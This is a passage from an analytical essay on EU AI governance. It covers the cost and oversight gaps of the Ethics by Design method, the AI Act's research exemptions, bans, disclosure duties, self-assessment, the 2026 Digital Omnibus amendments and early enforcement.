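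The method may also be too much work, since it asks developers to read some 30 pages, adapt six phases to their own way of working and carry out dozens of tasks. The authors reply that nobody can take ethics seriously in a few hours, that a team has to learn the method only once, and that even half a percent of the time spent on a project could amount to weeks or months. That estimate holds only for large projects. In a project of five person-years, or about 1,100 working days, half a percent is five or six days, which leaves roughly 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. The guidance lets teams scale the work to the type of research, which makes it more manageable but also gives busy teams a reason to skip the harder parts.

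### Who checks, and who can stop a project

None of these replies explains who checks that developers have done the tasks. Dainow and Brey want each organisation to name people responsible for ethics and give them the authority to enforce their decisions. In a small organisation, this could be a part-time role for a senior developer, who would then check the work of close colleagues, or even their own. Dainow and Brey also want independent third parties to be able to audit systems, but they do not require anyone to commission an audit. The Horizon Europe review uses outside experts, but they mainly judge a plan before the work begins. Later checks depend largely on whether these experts ask for them.

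A similar problem arises when ethics conflicts with a project's purpose. Dainow and Brey write that if a system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the ethical values, the project "should not proceed". This is as firm as anything in the 2019 guidelines, but the decision again falls to the organisation that wants to build the system. For lesser conflicts, where a team cannot meet a requirement for technical reasons, the requirement's importance is to be "a factor in determining approval", but Dainow and Brey do not specify whose approval.

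In the March 2021 version of its guidance, the European Commission told applicants that some aims, such as deceiving or manipulating people, might be inherently problematic and "could not be funded". The July version still called such aims inherently problematic but dropped the plain warning about funding. Reviewers could still find a proposal unacceptable, so the change may have had little practical effect.

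No published evaluation appears to cover how many projects have used Ethics by Design or whether it changed the systems they built. The method has had some influence, and AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) uses a definition in line with the one in the guidance, but that doesn't show that the tasks work. The Commission is well placed to find out, since it receives the self-assessments and could compare projects that promised to use the method with similar ones that did not. Until someone makes such a comparison, the guidance is not evidence that voluntary design ethics works or that it is insufficient.

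### Research outside the AI Act

Ethics by Design remains useful because the AI Act exempts much research. Legislators added the exemptions after critics objected that early drafts had none. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two main provisions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

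A university team that builds and uses a model only to study bias in recruitment should fall under Article 2(6). A company developing a recruitment tool can rely on Article 2(8) while it works in the laboratory, but not once it tests the tool on real job applicants.

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the act's exemption for science is narrower than it looks. On their reading, it covers a system that researchers use in-house or hand directly to a collaborator, but a system that might also serve product development fails the "sole purpose" test. Publication is a greater difficulty because AI researchers routinely upload their models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which may count as placing them on the market even if the download is free. This argument is not conclusive, since the act also requires a "commercial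 activity", a term whose meaning Wernick and Meding accept is unclear. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that others have also asked for more detail on the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products.

The records and bias tests that Ethics by Design calls for could help researchers comply with the act later if they expect their work to become a product. For research that stays exempt, Recital 25 of the act calls for "recognised ethical and professional standards" but sets out no procedure for checking them. Horizon Europe has one, but only for the projects it funds. A privately funded laboratory must still obey other laws such as the GDPR, but it doesn't have to show its plans to the Commission's ethics experts.

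## What the AI Act made binding and what it left voluntary

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, welcomed the Act as the world's first binding law on AI. The other, Dragoș Tudorache, called it a starting point and said that much work lay ahead. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, says the law was needed because existing legislation was insufficient for the challenges AI may bring. The Commission had argued much the same in 2021, and it did not claim either time that the ethics guidelines had failed.

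The overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The act bans a few practices. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates a loan applicant's credit, must meet detailed requirements. For chatbots and AI-generated content, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The remaining systems carry almost no new obligations. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

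### The seven requirements in the law

The expert group wrote its seven requirements for every AI system, but legislators made most of them binding only for high-risk systems. Readers can trace each requirement in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text of the Act.

| Requirement | Articles | What the law demands |
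|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | People can override or stop the system, and deployers assign competent staff to oversee it |
| Robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Providers manage risks throughout the system's life and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Providers use relevant and sufficiently representative data; the GDPR still governs privacy |
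| Transparency | 12, 13, 50, 86 | Automatic logs, instructions for deployers, disclosure of AI, explanations of decisions |
| Fairness | 10, 16 | Providers look for bias in their data, correct it, and make systems accessible to people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 55, 95 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce risks to society; for other AI, voluntary codes can cover well-being |
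| Accountability | 11, 17, 43, 85 | Technical documentation, quality management, a conformity assessment and a right to complain |

The move from voluntary guidelines to binding rules can matter a great deal for transparency. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system and refuses an applicant a loan because of her score. Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank instructions that help it interpret the score. Article 26 requires the bank to tell the applicant that it uses such a system, and Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the 2019 ethics guidelines, the bank's developers had only a question on a voluntary checklist.

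The technical weakness of 2019 remains, however. The provider must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so it can apparently sell a system with little ability to do so, and the bank would still owe the applicant an explanation.

The law also settles whether developers may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to check for bias. The guidelines had left them to weigh this use against protecting the data. Article 4a permits providers and deployers to use such data if the check strictly requires it and no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers still have to judge what is strictly necessary.

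Well-being became the least binding of the guidelines' requirements, because the Commission had considered it too vague for a legal act. The final text lists protecting democracy and the environment among the act's purposes, and the Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce AI's energy use. For high-risk systems, Article 27 comes closest to a binding duty on well-being. It requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, under Article 55.

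### Recital 27 and the voluntary codes

The guidelines appear in Recital 27, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". This is a weaker name than the expert group's, which called the seven "requirements" and kept "principles" for the more abstract level above them. Under the recital, developers should build them into AI models "when possible", and codes of conduct should "in any case" draw on them.

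Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included an Article 4a that would have obliged everyone the act covered to make their best efforts to follow six of the seven principles in the ethics guidelines, all except accountability. The final act dropped this article, and a different Article 4a now covers sensitive data. Regulators would have found the duty hard to enforce, but it would have applied to low-risk systems, which now have only voluntary codes.

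Article 95 governs those codes. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER X*, a law firm's copy of the 2024 wording, lists what they may cover, including the ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. Companies can write the codes themselves, alone or through their associations. In *Would the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Deliver the Necessary Protections?*, Clarke (2021) called the equivalent article in the proposal "the cheapest possible form of window-dressing". He complained that it did not mention the guidelines, and he suspected corporate lobbying but offered no evidence of it. The final article mentions the guidelines, but his main objection, that nobody can enforce a voluntary code, still applies.

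The codes improve on the 2019 guidelines in one respect. They must have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, and the Commission must evaluate their "impact and effectiveness" by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. The pilot of the guidelines' assessment list did not include such an evaluation.

### What became of the red lines

Legislators were more willing than the expert group to name unacceptable uses. Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up four red lines, which the group softened into "critical concerns". The AI Act banned two of these uses, required disclosure for another and did not cover the fourth.

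The AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons. Article 2 excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion partly reflects the limits of EU power, since member states remain responsible for national security.

The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments, whereas the sentence that the group deleted from its draft concerned only governments. That sentence contained the word "never", but the ban applies only when a score based on people's behaviour or personality leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A city would probably break the law if it moved tenants down its housing list because they had parking fines, but a bank should be able to consider whether an applicant had repaid earlier loans.

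The act also bans the police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions:

- searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- the prevention of a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- the search for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions to the ban, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can begin first and request approval within 24 hours. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them. The ban does not cover private companies, which remain subject to the GDPR's rules on biometric data. These rules are close to the expert group's draft, which described automatic identification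 as worrying but sometimes desirable. However, the police now need permission from someone outside the force, whereas the guidelines left the judgment to the people who built or used the system.

Legislators added bans that Metzinger and Bergmann had not listed. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

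### What the duty to disclose adds

For covert AI, the fourth of these concerns, Article 50 contains a rule for chatbots similar to the one in the draft guidelines, and comparing the two shows what a law adds to a guideline:

- **Someone responsible:** the provider must design the chatbot so that users learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first use it.
- **A date:** the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.
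- **An authority:** national market surveillance authorities enforce it in most cases, and anyone can complain to them.
- **A fine:** up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a set of answers from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. The amendments gave extra time only for marking AI-generated content, and only to providers whose systems were already on the market.

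The legal rule is weaker than the guideline in one way, because a provider does not have to disclose what would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It also demands less than Ethics by Design, which asks developers to test whether users have understood the notice.

### Self-assessment, standards and redress

Smuha, who coordinated the expert group that worked on the guidelines, and Karen Yeung, who was a member, doubt that the act will protect the public as well as it appears to. In *The European Union's AI Act*, they argue that the act leaves critical regulatory tasks "largely to AI providers themselves", without adequate oversight or redress.

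A provider first decides whether the high-risk rules apply to its system. Under Article 6, it can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Smuha and Yeung trace this option to the Council's position of December 2022 and note that Parliament, which otherwise wanted a stricter law, kept it. The provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, and it cannot use this exception for systems that profile people.

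Providers also carry out most conformity assessments. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body. A company that sells recruitment software itself checks whether the software meets the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on it. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedures for those products, which often involve an outside body.

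Many of the requirements are also open to interpretation. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies are to supply the detail in harmonised standards. These bodies are private organisations, and industry experts do much of the drafting. Providers who follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law, which gives technical committees considerable influence over questions such as how much bias is acceptable. Legislators evidently saw this risk, because Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards are late or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

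The Commission defended self-assessment in its 2021 proposal. It considered it reasonable for providers to check their own systems before sale, with strong enforcement afterwards, because AI was changing quickly and few outside auditors yet had the necessary expertise. The product-safety model also let manufacturers handle AI through procedures they already knew. The act allows the Commission to extend outside checks to other high-risk uses if self-assessment works badly and enough qualified bodies exist.

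This is a reasonable case for a new field. Self-assessment under the act is also more serious than filling in the expert group's checklist, because providers must keep their documentation for ten years, show it to the authorities on request, and pay a fine if they break the rules. But outside scrutiny will mostly come after a system is in use, which the Commission itself had called a weakness of existing law. The duty to inform people about high-risk systems should at least help victims learn that AI was involved.

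Smuha and Yeung also object to the product-safety model itself, which regulates AI much like toys or fertilisers even though AI's effects depend on the institutions that use it. The same scoring software may be harmless in one office and discriminatory in another. Article 27's fundamental rights assessment partly meets this objection because the deployer carries it out for a particular use, but most private companies are exempt.

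Redress improved during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal gave affected people no rights, while the final act lets them complain to an authority and, for most of the listed high-risk uses, demand an explanation. Neither right brings compensation. The Commission had left that to a separate AI liability directive, proposed in September 2022, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

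A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap by covering software. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. The loan applicant can therefore obtain an explanation under the AI Act, but if it reveals discrimination, she must seek damages under other laws.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

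Other critics think the act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have started.

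| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudifier" apps, and the marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
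| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. She is largely right about the high-risk requirements, whose substance hardly changed. But the delay will have lasting effects, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could sell the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

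Some changes went beyond timing. The act had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that legislators also exempted machinery from direct application of the act, leaving the Commission to set AI requirements under the machinery law.

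The amendments also banned AI systems that produce intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. A provider breaks the law if it builds a system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

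### Enforcement so far

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. In August 2026 it gained new powers, including evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

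*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 companies for information about safety, security and copyright. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law, and no fine under the act appears to have become public by early December 2026.

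The bans and most other duties depend on national authorities for enforcement, and some countries are not ready. In late November, a few days before the EU ban on nudifier apps took effect, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).
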